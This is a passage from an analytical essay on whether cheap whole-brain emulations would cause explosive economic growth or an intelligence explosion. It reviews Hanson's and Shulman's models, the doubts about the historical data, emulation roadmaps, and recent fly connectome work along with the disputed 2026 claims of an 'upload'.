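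The answer depends heavily on how we assume eras end. If the distribution allows a few eras to be extremely long, the same three observations give only about a 9 percent chance of a new era within four doublings. Two transitions are too few to show which distribution is right, so both figures are better treated as starting points that stronger evidence could easily change.

A deeper objection is that the eras may not be distinct. Britain's output grew by about 0.6 percent a year between 1476 and 1781, doubling roughly every 115 years, which is far faster than Hanson's farming mode and far slower than his industrial one. A process that speeds up at random can also look like a series of steps, and fitting several exponentials to it will yield several eras. Each extra mode adds parameters, which make almost any curve fit the past better.

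Defenders of distinct eras can reply that farming changed how people obtained food and that industry arrived together with cities, smaller families and new forms of government. The case for a sharp change is stronger for farming, because a society that grows its food can expand in ways that a society of hunters cannot. For industry, historians have proposed so many contributing changes that defenders would need to explain why they all happened together. If growth usually accelerates in smaller and more frequent steps, counting only two transitions underestimates how often it accelerates, but there is also less reason to expect the next step to speed up growth by a factor of 60 or 250.

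### Guesses about ancient populations

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel questions the data behind all these models. He found very little evidence that growth had been accelerating for thousands of years. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he argues that a single transition explains this at least as well as a long-standing trend. Most of the figures for earlier periods are extremely unreliable. The best-known population series, compiled by the economist Michael Kremer, appears to take its values for 10,000 to 400 BC from a single source.

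Roodman weighted his observations using a climate database that puts the uncertainty in world population at 5 percent for 1900, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC. To test whether such errors mattered, he raised all the figures in line with their uncertainty, then lowered them. The median date of the explosion stayed between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that errors in the same direction matter little, but it does less to answer Garfinkel's objection that the early figures may not show the shape of growth at all. If a regression on the population figures stops at 1700, ordinary exponential growth is within its margin of error.

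The figures for Hanson's hunting era are weaker still. He took his estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BC from a 1984 article by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the inhabited area in that article by its population density and got 9.65 million, about 19 times as many. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss agreed that there was probably an error. Hanson's starting figure of 10,000 people is also doubtful, because geneticists inferred it from modern DNA, which is evidence of how many people left descendants. The total population may have been much larger.

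The forecast depends on the assumed length of the hunting era. If the population grew from 10,000 to 4 million over 200,000 years instead of 2 million, it doubled about every 23,000 years. Growth under farming was then only about 25 times as fast as under hunting, not 250. A 25-fold speed-up from a 15-year doubling time would make the economy double about every seven months. This would still be a singularity in Hanson's sense, but growth would be much slower than doubling every week.

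The number of doublings in the modern era is also uncertain. According to Roodman, De Long multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by four to allow for improvements in the quality and variety of goods, but did not adjust earlier centuries in this way. Two of the ten doublings that Hanson counts under industry probably come from this adjustment. Without them, the present era would have lasted about eight doublings, between farming's seven and hunting's nine, and would not look overdue to end.

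If Garfinkel is right, the record contains one well-documented speed-up. That shows growth can change dramatically, but it is a very poor basis for estimating how often this happens or how large the next change will be. Any estimate of the probability of a faster era would therefore have to rest mostly on causal arguments about particular technologies.

### Growth by equal steps

Some recent evidence points towards slower growth. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence, across countries and periods, that total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) grows by roughly equal amounts each year. Growth theory normally assumes that it grows exponentially, with each year's gain proportional to the level already reached. The researchers' statistical method selected this additive model over the exponential one even when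 they gave it a low initial probability, and the additive model also matched professional forecasts better.

The difference becomes large over time. Suppose productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 in the first year. If productivity keeps growing at 2 percent a year, it doubles about every 35 years. If it keeps rising by 2 a year instead, the first doubling takes 50 years and the second takes 100, and by then the growth rate has fallen from 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

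If the additive trend continued, there would therefore be no new era, and productivity growth would gradually fall as a percentage. This is evidence against expecting a singularity simply because growth has been exponential or faster. It is weaker evidence against a new era with a new cause, because Jones and colleagues measured the constant yearly gain in economies where people did the research. Yudkowsky's objection to extending Moore's Law applies here too, since the size of each year's gain could change if machines took over that work.

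## Would cheap emulations cause an intelligence explosion, or only faster growth?

Hanson's series of growth eras doesn't explain what would cause the next speed-up, but his 2001 working paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, models how machine workers would affect an economy. It adds machines that can do people's jobs to a textbook model of growth. Emulations, which he then called uploads, were one way of getting such machines.

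Machines can complement workers by making them more productive, or substitute for them by taking over their work. Carriages made horses more useful, for example, and cars later replaced them. Hanson wanted a single model in which computers first raise wages and later push them down.

### Hanson's growth model

The model's production equation is:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, for example, 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.25 percent. Labour is the sum of human and machine workers, who do the same jobs equally well.

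A machine worker costs as much as an ordinary computer of the same size, and both get cheaper at a steady rate. At first people are cheaper, so nobody builds machine workers, and wages rise in line with output per person. Eventually a machine worker earns its owner as much as an ordinary computer does, and investors build both. Competition then makes wages fall as fast as computer prices. People who own a fixed share of the capital can still grow rich, because total output rises so quickly.

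While all the workers are human, steady growth is:

g = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Once machine workers dominate, it becomes:

g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Here a is the growth rate of general technology, n is the growth rate of the human population, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson chose values he considered conservative: 0.25 for α, 0.5 for β, 0.02 for γ, 1 percent for a and 1.5 percent for n. He assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35 percent. Growth then rises from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent, so the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

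The weight on falling computer prices rises from 0.02 to 0.27 because cheaper computers now make the whole workforce cheaper. The denominator also falls, from 0.48 to 0.23, because machine workers restore the link between output and the size of the workforce.

In this model, machine workers speed up growth mostly because they keep getting cheaper. If computer prices stopped falling once machine workers took over, the second formula would give growth of 4.3 percent, the same as before.

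This conclusion depends on Hanson's cautious assumption that doubling every input less than doubles output. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) assume instead that doubling labour and capital doubles output. Even with constant hardware prices, the economy in their model grows by more than 30 percent a year if a machine worker costs $15,000 and people invest a fifth of output. They get roughly that cost by assuming software as efficient as the human brain. At $150,000 per worker, growth that fast would require people to invest everything they produce. An early emulation could well cost that much, so such growth would depend heavily on how efficiently emulations run.

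Erdil and Besiroglu summarize Hanson's result as the economy growing about as fast as computing improves. The two rates match so closely partly because of the values Hanson chose. When he raised the three exponents by a fifth and adjusted general technology to keep the earlier growth rate, the doubling time fell below six months, making growth about four times as fast as the improvement in computing. The broader link between computing and economic growth is more robust. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also finds that once computers can do all economically valuable work, the expansion of computing drives output growth.

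Hanson's causal model therefore supports a singularity as he defines it, but a much smaller one than his growth series predicted. In the model, growth becomes about ten times faster, whereas the series implied growth 60 to 250 times faster and an economy that doubles within weeks.

### The plateau

In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson explained why machines could replace people slowly for centuries and then do so very quickly. He pictured the tasks in an economy as a landscape, with the highest ground for the tasks at which people have the greatest advantage. Machines do the tasks that are under water. As machines get cheaper or better, the sea rises and they take over more tasks, but they also make the tasks still on dry land more valuable. For example, mass-produced cars reduced the pay of saddle makers and raised the pay of machinists and designers.

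A small fall in the price of automation can replace workers in most jobs at once if those jobs become worth automating at similar prices. Hanson expected this to happen with emulations because their relative abilities across most tasks would be close to those of people. An emulation cheap enough to replace an engineer would be nearly cheap enough to replace a lawyer or a manager. The change could therefore be abrupt even if the price of emulations fell smoothly and everybody could see it falling.

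The plateau doesn't have to be completely flat. In one version of the 2001 model, the human advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile of jobs as at the 25th. Machines go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years if computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows 22 percent a year.

Some work might remain for humans, such as services that customers want from a real person. When Hanson gave human labour a permanent exponent of 0.05, the economy's doubling time rose from 18 months to 27. The slowdown is mild because his production equation lets the economy keep growing even when one input is scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss a more serious possibility, in which a few essential tasks that machines cannot do hold back everything else. This objection applies less to emulations than to most machines, because an accurate emulation could do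 any mental work the original person could and, with a good enough robot body, physical work too.

Hanson gave three reasons why growth would speed up after the plateau flooded:

- Firms could make capable workers much faster than parents and schools can raise them, which could easily double or quadruple growth rates.
- The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so the cost of workers would fall at that faster rate.
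- A faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on developing them, so computing itself would improve faster.

None of these requires machines to become more intelligent than people. But the main 2001 model leaves out the effect of growth on computing. Its technology improves at a fixed rate however fast the economy grows, and this assumption is why growth settles at a new steady rate.

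Hanson tried a variant in which technology improves with accumulated experience of production, set up to reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. When he lowered the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time fell to 13 months. At 0.24 there was no steady rate, and growth kept accelerating. The variant is hard to take literally, since a small amount of ordinary automation would set off an explosion. But it shows how much Hanson's prediction of a new steady rate depends on leaving out the feedback from production to technology. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, make a similar point about an economy run by machines that build machines. If each machine always builds the same number of new ones per year, growth is exponential, but if that number rises, the growth rate rises too.

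### "More of the same but faster"

Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom" (November 2008), which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, describes the arrival of emulations in more detail. He expected the economy to settle into a new, faster growth rate, as it had after farming and industry. He thought a rich society of emulations would explore ways of reorganizing minds, but would make the easy improvements first and find later ones much harder.

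Yudkowsky commented that emulations are just people in silicon instead of carbon. He saw neither Good's intelligence explosion nor Vinge's horizon in the scenario, which he called "just more of the same but faster". That fairly describes an economy in which workers become cheaper and more numerous but no better at designing minds. It also shows a gap in McAllister's argument, because Hanson's models might predict a singularity in economic growth, while the event Yudkowsky compared to the origin of life was an intelligence explosion.

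Yudkowsky also doubted that emulations would remain mere copies of human minds. Hanson had written that engineers would look for shortcuts, check that the emulation stayed sane, and soon make it several orders of magnitude cheaper to run. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who could make emulations a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane could also upgrade them. He wrote that making an emulated bird vastly more efficient without understanding how it works is very different from just emulating the whole bird.

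Hanson answered that he was measuring the savings against a first emulation that would probably be far too detailed. Engineers who don't know which features of a neuron matter would include as many as they could. Later they could leave some out and see whether the emulation still behaved normally.

This reply is good within its scope, because trimming and upgrading require different tests. Engineers can test a trimmed emulation by giving it and the original the same problems and looking for differences, but an upgraded emulation is supposed to behave differently, so they would need another way to tell an improved mind from a damaged one. Hanson's reply also implies a limit on the efficiency gains from trimming. If the first emulation contains a thousand times more detail than it needs, trimming can double its efficiency about ten times at most.

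Yudkowsky could still be right that upgrades would follow. Natural selection improved brains without anyone understanding how they worked, and engineers could do something similar by making many slightly altered emulations and keeping the best. Most alterations would probably do harm, and creating damaged minds on purpose would be seriously wrong. Testing a mind on difficult problems also takes time, although faster hardware would shorten the wait.

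*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws a similar distinction for AI research. It criticizes earlier models for measuring all progress in units of efficiency, as if making a system cheaper were the same as making it more capable. A thousand copies of an average programmer may do a thousand times as much routine work without having an idea that one exceptional programmer would have.

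Emulations could also cause an intelligence explosion without upgrading themselves, by writing a superhuman AI. Carl Shulman asked Hanson to imagine an AI researcher who could study for a hundred subjective years in eight hours and then split into a million copies, each running a thousand times faster than a person. He asked whether such a group would really fail to write a superhuman AI within a month. Hanson replied that his post had assumed emulation without other forms of machine intelligence. That assumption is a reasonable way to isolate the effects of emulation, but emulated programmers would have strong reasons to work on AI. Faster growth might then last only a short time before their AI set off an intelligence explosion.

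### Shulman's feedback model

Shulman tried to work out when improvements in emulation software would speed up further improvements. His 2008 post, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, starts from the point where a project can run an emulated engineer for less than a human engineer's wages. The project no longer has to recruit and train people, because an emulated engineer can learn a new subject at high speed and then be copied as many times as the hardware allows. Hardware then replaces expertise as the main limit on research.

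He defined s as the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving emulation design, h as the amount of hardware, and e as the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The stock of research therefore grows at the rate:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

More research makes emulations more efficient, so the same hardware can run more researchers. Shulman wrote that steady doubling would require e to be "a very specific function of s", and a different one for each value of h. If e were much lower, progress would become very slow. With ten times the hardware, an intelligence explosion would begin immediately.

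One reader asked for somebody to explain this with equations. A simple way to do so is to make e proportional to s^r, where r is the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total stock of research doubles. Let s₀ be the stock at the start, and let x be s/s₀. Suppose there is just enough hardware for the emulated researchers to match all previous research in one year at their initial efficiency. Measuring time in years, the equation becomes:

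dx/dt = x^r

If r is 0.5, the solution is x = (1 + t/2)², so x reaches 4 after two years. If r is 1, x grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69 years. If r is 2, x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one year. The pattern is easier to see in the time that each doubling takes:

| r | First doubling of x | Second | Third | First doubling with ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 years | 1.17 years | 1.66 years | 30 days |
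| 1 | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 25 days |
| 2 | 0.50 years | 0.25 years | 0.125 years | 18 days |

Ten times the hardware makes every stage ten times faster. With r at 0.5, x reaches 4 after 0.2 years instead of two, but each doubling still takes about 41 percent longer than the one before. With r at 2, x becomes infinite after 0.1 years. So r determines whether growth slows down, stays steady or accelerates, and h only sets the pace. This holds for any function e(s), not just a power of s, because h disappears from the equation if we measure time in units of 1/h.

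Shulman's statement is therefore mistaken about the kind of growth, because extra hardware cannot turn a process with diminishing returns into one that accelerates. He is right in the narrower sense that doubling at a particular speed, such as once a year, requires a different function for each amount of hardware. *Why AI may not foom* describes a similar model of a self-improving AI, in which twice the hardware produces upgrades twice as fast.

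For people living through the change, though, the pace of growth could matter more than the kind of growth. Shulman imagined thousands of people building the first cheap emulation and a government then running many millions of copies. If 5,000 people had worked for ten years and five million emulations then took over, the emulations would match all of the earlier research in less than four days. Even with r at 0.5, emulations would be about 50 times more efficient after a year. Most observers would reasonably call this an explosion, even though the growth rate would be falling.

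That calculation assumes that a thousand times as many researchers make a thousand times as much progress. In practice they would duplicate some work and wait for one another's results. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) allows for this with an exponent, λ, on research labour. If λ is 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast, and ten years of human work takes them nearly four months. Its second exponent, β, measures how much harder new ideas become to find. When all the gains are in efficiency, growth accelerates only if λ/β is greater than 1. Shulman's model is the special case in which λ is 1 and r is 1/β.

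### How large is r?

Nobody in 2008 had measured r for emulation software, and figures from other fields vary widely. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one-third for λ/β in the economy as a whole. For semiconductors they infer a figure of about 5, assuming that industry gained nothing from research elsewhere. A forecaster could therefore predict either a slowdown or an explosion, depending on which field they assumed emulation software would resemble. Thorstad (2024) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on insufficiently supported growth assumptions. In Shulman's model, the assumption that needs support is that r remains at least 1.

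Hanson later gave some reasons to expect a low value. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reprints a passage in which Hanson compares brains to cities and ecosystems, where having many good details matters more than the overall architecture. Improving such a system would take many small changes rather than a few powerful ones. Hanson also denied that intelligence is vastly more productive in research than in other work. He was arguing mainly against an explosion in a single small project, but slow, piecemeal improvement would also hold back a whole economy of emulations.

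His point about excess detail suggests that r would also change over time. Suppose that r starts at 2 but trimming can make emulations at most a thousand times more efficient. They would reach this limit about 11 days before the date when the equation gives an infinite result. From then on, r would be zero, and research would continue at a steady thousand times its original pace. A short explosion could therefore end in fast but steady research, which fits part of what both Shulman and Hanson expected.

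The model also holds hardware fixed, as Shulman said he did for the short run. If hardware instead doubles every two years for reasons outside the model, and r is 0.5, the number of emulated researchers eventually doubles every year. This resembles Hanson's growth model, where falling computer prices also sustain fast growth without making it accelerate.

If the emulations design better hardware, they create a second feedback. If the amount of hardware grows in proportion to s^q, the two exponents add, and growth accelerates when r + q is greater than 1. Software improvements with an r of 0.5 would not cause an explosion alone, but they would if combined with hardware research that had a q of 0.6. A fixed stock of hardware, however large, cannot have this effect. Factories take time to build, so this second feedback would probably be slower than one that needed only new software.

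### Hardware waiting for software

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a popular argument that cheap hardware would lead to human-level AI before 2060. The argument assumes that once computers match the brain's processing power, programmers will develop the software within about two decades.

*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarizes a talk by Sandberg and Shulman. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Sandberg and Shulman suggested that AI might depend on rare ideas that have to come one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't do what 1,000 people could do in ten.

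They concluded that an early singularity would probably be gentler than a late one. If hardware is the main obstacle, the first human-level AI will need one of the largest computers anyone can afford. Little capacity will be left to run copies, so at first an intelligence explosion can go only as fast as hardware improves. If software is the main obstacle, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once researchers find those ideas, they will be able to run many copies of the AI, or much faster ones, almost immediately. Sandberg called this spare capacity a "hardware overhang" and thought it would be hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth singularity.

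Sandberg pointed out that the argument also applies to emulation if neuroscience is the obstacle. Hanson guessed in 2008 that computers and scanners would be ready before the models of neuron parts. If the models arrived 20 years after the hardware was good enough, and computer prices halved every two years, an emulation would cost about a thousandth of what it would have cost when the hardware was first ready. The order of events Hanson expected therefore suggests a more sudden start than his comparison with earlier eras does.

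An overhang makes h larger but doesn't change r, so growth could start very fast without continuing to accelerate. Ideas also have to come in sequence, which counts against Shulman's 2008 assumption that research speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers. Emulations could partly avoid this limit by thinking faster instead of working in larger groups, but experiments on living brains would take as long as before. Experiments on the emulations themselves would go faster, though they would compete with the emulated researchers for hardware. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* treats computing for experiments as a separate input to AI research and holds it constant.

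An overly detailed first emulation could use up most of a hardware overhang. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if the software were as efficient as a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. If each emulation needed a thousand times as much computing, the same chips would run only 10,000. Trimming the excess detail could raise the number to 10 million, about as many researchers as the world has now, without any deeper understanding of minds.

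### Where growth would have to stop

Faster growth reaches physical limits sooner, whether or not it keeps accelerating. Natural resources would probably not prevent a large initial speed-up. Trammell and Korinek note that payments for them make up less than 5 percent of income, and that people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the Earth. But a 5,000-fold increase is only about 12 doublings. If energy use grew in proportion to output, an economy that doubled every 15 years would need all of that sunlight after about 180 years. With the 18-month doubling time in Hanson's 2001 model, it would take about 19 years. At his 2008 forecast of doubling every week to every month, it would take between three months and a year.

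More efficient machines would postpone the limit, and Shulman pointed to unused energy and minerals elsewhere in the solar system. But reaching them would take time, and an economy that doubles every month would soon need them. Hanson wrote in "Emulations Go Foom" that after a few years of such growth, the economy might enter an even faster era or run into ultimate limits.

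## How likely is whole-brain emulation, and how soon?

All of these growth rates assume that somebody has built an emulation. To build one, technicians would have to preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph every slice finely enough to show individual synapses. Software would trace each neuron from slice to slice to produce a wiring diagram, or connectome. A connectome shows which cells connect but much less about how each cell responds to its inputs, so the builders would have to fit their models of neurons to measurements of living ones. They would also need a computer large enough to run the model, a simulated body, and some way to test whether the result behaves like the original.

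Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) worked through these steps in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that followed a workshop in Oxford. They distinguished simulation, which only has to match a system's outward behaviour, from emulation, which also has to match the internal causes of that behaviour down to some level of detail. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) keep this distinction in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if it were asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, its answer would probably be made up, because a diary contains far too little information to work out the details of the writer's brain.

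Sandberg and Bostrom also ranked degrees of success. A "species generic" emulation would show the full range of human behaviour and could learn. An individual emulation would also keep most of one person's memories and skills. Beyond that, an emulation might fill a social role, for example by doing a job to an employer's satisfaction. Hanson's economic argument depends on emulations that can work like this, since copying is most valuable when the original has already learned a trade. A generic emulation might become such a worker more slowly, through schooling. Forecasters don't always have the same degree of success in mind.

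### How much detail?

Nobody knows how much detail a brain emulation needs. A programmer can emulate an old computer without modelling the currents in its circuits, because only their effect on the machine's logic matters. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the brain has a similar cut-off somewhere between atoms and whole regions, below which the details stop affecting behaviour. If the brain has no such cut-off, emulation isn't feasible.

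Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, and in an informal poll, workshop participants favoured levels 4 to 6. Two participants hoped that a coarser level would be enough, and two thought that level 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. The table gives the computing power that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for some of the levels, and the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough of it.

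| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Optimistic year | Cautious year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Firing of neurons, state of synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 8 | Also proteins and their states | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

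The optimistic dates are based on the price trend for supercomputers, where the price of a given amount of computing was falling tenfold every 3.7 years. The cautious dates are based on ordinary computers, where the same drop took 6.4 years. Level 5 requires 10,000 times as much computing as level 4, which adds about 15 years on the supercomputer trend and 26 on the ordinary one. A project with $1 billion to spend could start 11 years sooner on the first trend or 19 on the second. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulations should be possible before mid-century.

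The physicist Richard Jones argues that emulating a brain would require simulating its molecules, and that the project is therefore infeasible. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of online notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, cites his argument as a sign of how contentious the required level of detail is. If Jones is right that molecules must be simulated, the roadmap's figures support his conclusion that the project is infeasible. The date therefore depends more on how much biological detail an emulation needs than on the price of computers.

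### Distributions and surveys

Hanson's 2008 estimate of two to six decades puts whole-brain emulation between about 2028 and 2068. Part of his reasoning, given in IEEE Spectrum, was that neuroscientists already had good enough models of some parts of neurons after only modest effort, and he saw no reason to expect the other parts to be harder. But researchers tend to model the easy parts first, which is a reason to expect the remaining parts to be harder.

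Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned guesses of this kind into a distribution. His program drew a random value for each unknown, calculated when the hardware, scanning and neuroscience needed for an emulation would all be ready, and repeated this 100,000 times. The level of detail varied around level 5, and the computing budget ranged from $1 million to $1 billion. Sandberg assumed that serious work on scanning a whole brain would begin within the following 30 years and take about a decade, give or take another decade. For the neuroscience, he used a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

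He extended the trend in computing in three ways. The last three columns of the table cover only the runs in which emulation arrived.

| Trend in computing power per dollar | Runs where hardware is never good enough | A quarter arrive by | Half arrive by | Three-quarters arrive by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off, main data | 20% | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 |
| Levels off, older data | 51% | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 |
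| Exponential, never levels off | none | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 |

Hanson's main complaint about an early version of Sandberg's model, in *Computing cost floor soon*, was that its curve made the cost of computing approach a permanent floor by about 2040. The complaint is reasonable, but Sandberg's exponential curve, which has no floor, gives a median half a century later because it follows the slower long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. The choice between two curves fitted to the same data therefore affects the forecast more than anything in the model about brains. Sandberg described the model as largely a combination of his own guesses.

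The model is more useful for estimating how much warning people would get. In the main version, hardware arrived last in 56 percent of runs, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. If hardware comes last, people will see emulated mice and monkeys years before anyone can afford to emulate a person. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow decades of little apparent progress, so emulation could surprise most people even though forecasters described it long ago.

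A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* similarly compares emulation to picking a lock. If an advanced civilization's technology were locked up nearby, steady progress in lock-picking would produce nothing useful until the door opened, and then a great deal at once. Emulation would likewise copy a finished design that nobody on Earth had worked out. Another participant replies that there are many stages between copying a brain and borrowing a few ideas from it, which would make the change more gradual.

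The same notes report a survey in which Müller and Bostrom asked AI researchers which research approaches "might contribute the most" to high-level machine intelligence, letting them choose several from a list. Of the respondents from the hundred most cited authors in AI, 0 percent chose emulation, compared with 46 percent of those from conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The groups gave very similar answers about the other approaches.

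The survey question was not about whether or when emulation would work, so these figures are not odds of success, though people sometimes treat them that way. Someone sure it would succeed in 2100 might have left it unticked because they expected other methods to get there sooner. The respondents were also experts on AI, not on brains. The survey does show that emulation, Hanson's favoured route, had almost no support among the most prominent people working on AI, the alternative.

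### Worms, flies, fish and mice

Schons led the project that produced the 2025 report and describes the state of the field in a 2026 essay, *Building Brains on a Computer*. The table combines figures from both.

| Animal | Neurons | Connectome | Neurons recorded at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten, complete | About half |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Tens of thousands |
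| Zebrafish larva | Under a million | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, under a millionth of the brain | Small samples from patients |

Sceptics usually start with the worm C. elegans. Biologists published its connectome, the map of its neural wiring, in 1986, but nobody has yet emulated the worm faithfully. This is partly because the wiring reveals less than people once hoped. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated worm neurons with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch. Living worms are also hard to record because they twist into loops and swing their heads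 as they crawl.

The most advanced worm model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the animal's zigzag crawling. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, points out that the model's connections never change, so it cannot learn, and that it does not copy any individual worm. Forty years of failure to emulate a worm with 300 neurons is good evidence that a connectome alone is not enough, but weaker evidence against emulation, because for most of that time nobody could make the other measurements the roadmap called for.

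Fly research has moved faster. The FlyWire consortium finished the connectome of a female fly's brain in 2024, mapping 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. A map of a male fly followed in September 2026. It covers over 166,000 neurons, including those in the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes how researchers can use the map to compare the sexes. Schons had expected a full zebrafish connectome in 2026, but in September the fly team still listed larval zebrafish among its next goals.

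### What the fly models can do

Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole fly brain in 2024. They included every neuron and connection from the FlyWire map but gave the neurons very simple rules, ignoring their shapes and most of their chemistry. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that real flies use for feeding, at rates that roughly matched recordings. They also used the model to identify pathways involved in grooming. Another group built a model of the fly's visual system from its wiring, and its predictions agreed with recordings from dozens of experiments.

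This is the best evidence so far that structure can reveal function, which counts in favour of emulation, but the results are narrow. Schons notes that most of the virtual brain stayed silent during the feeding test so as not to interfere, and that the model did not fly, socialize, learn or sing.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed while lights flickered in a picture of its brain. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports that Eon called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors" and announced that a mouse would be next. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the emulation has over 125,000 neurons.

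*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that Eon's engineers connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. When a simulated leg touched sugar, the program activated the matching sensory neurons and ran the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then read the activity of a few neurons that the engineers had picked by hand and translated it into commands such as "walk forward", "turn left" or "groom". The body moved, its sensory input changed, and the cycle began again.

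The body simulation already knew how to walk and groom, so the brain model only chose between ready-made behaviours. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. Eon itself called the picture of activity in the visual system "somewhat decorative". A script of three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. That objection defeats the claim of an upload, but it leaves open whether the brain model was doing something realistic internally.

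Some of the criticism came from people who want emulation to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, wrote that he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted the comment, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. If so, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, and so is any model that uses real wiring. Carboncopies, which advocates emulation, responded by calling for agreed criteria of success. Zanichelli and colleagues also say the field lacks such criteria.

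The male fly connectome prompted another round of videos in September, including one of a fly that appeared to play the video game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined how the videos were made and found that most did not demonstrate a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly's creator said the fly had trained heavily on one track and could not play others. Videos like these are a poor guide to progress because viewers judge a virtual animal by its movements, which programmers can produce without emulating a brain.

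### Size is not emulation

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). The simulation ran 120 times slower than real time. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. Because the connections were mostly educated guesses, the simulation was a useful test of hardware but could not have contained anyone's memories.

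On the roadmap's optimistic trend, $1 million should have bought enough computing for a level 4 model by 2019. Five years later, the experiment used 14,000 GPUs, which cost far more, and its simulation still ran much slower than real time. This was mainly because processors had to wait for one another's messages, a delay that the roadmap's count of operations per second leaves out. Schons estimates that even a very simple model of a human brain would need about 20,000 GPUs.

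Recording the activity of living brains is a bigger obstacle than hardware. The best optical methods record about a million mouse neurons some 20 times per second, which gives 20 million readings per second. Recording every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times per second would take 14 billion, or 700 times as many, and a human brain would take about 17 trillion. Microscopes can't see deep into living tissue, and electrodes damage it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect whole-brain recordings of mammals to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. They propose learning in small animals how structure determines activity, then applying those rules to larger brains that researchers can scan but not fully record, though nobody has yet shown that this works.

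### How AI has changed the pace

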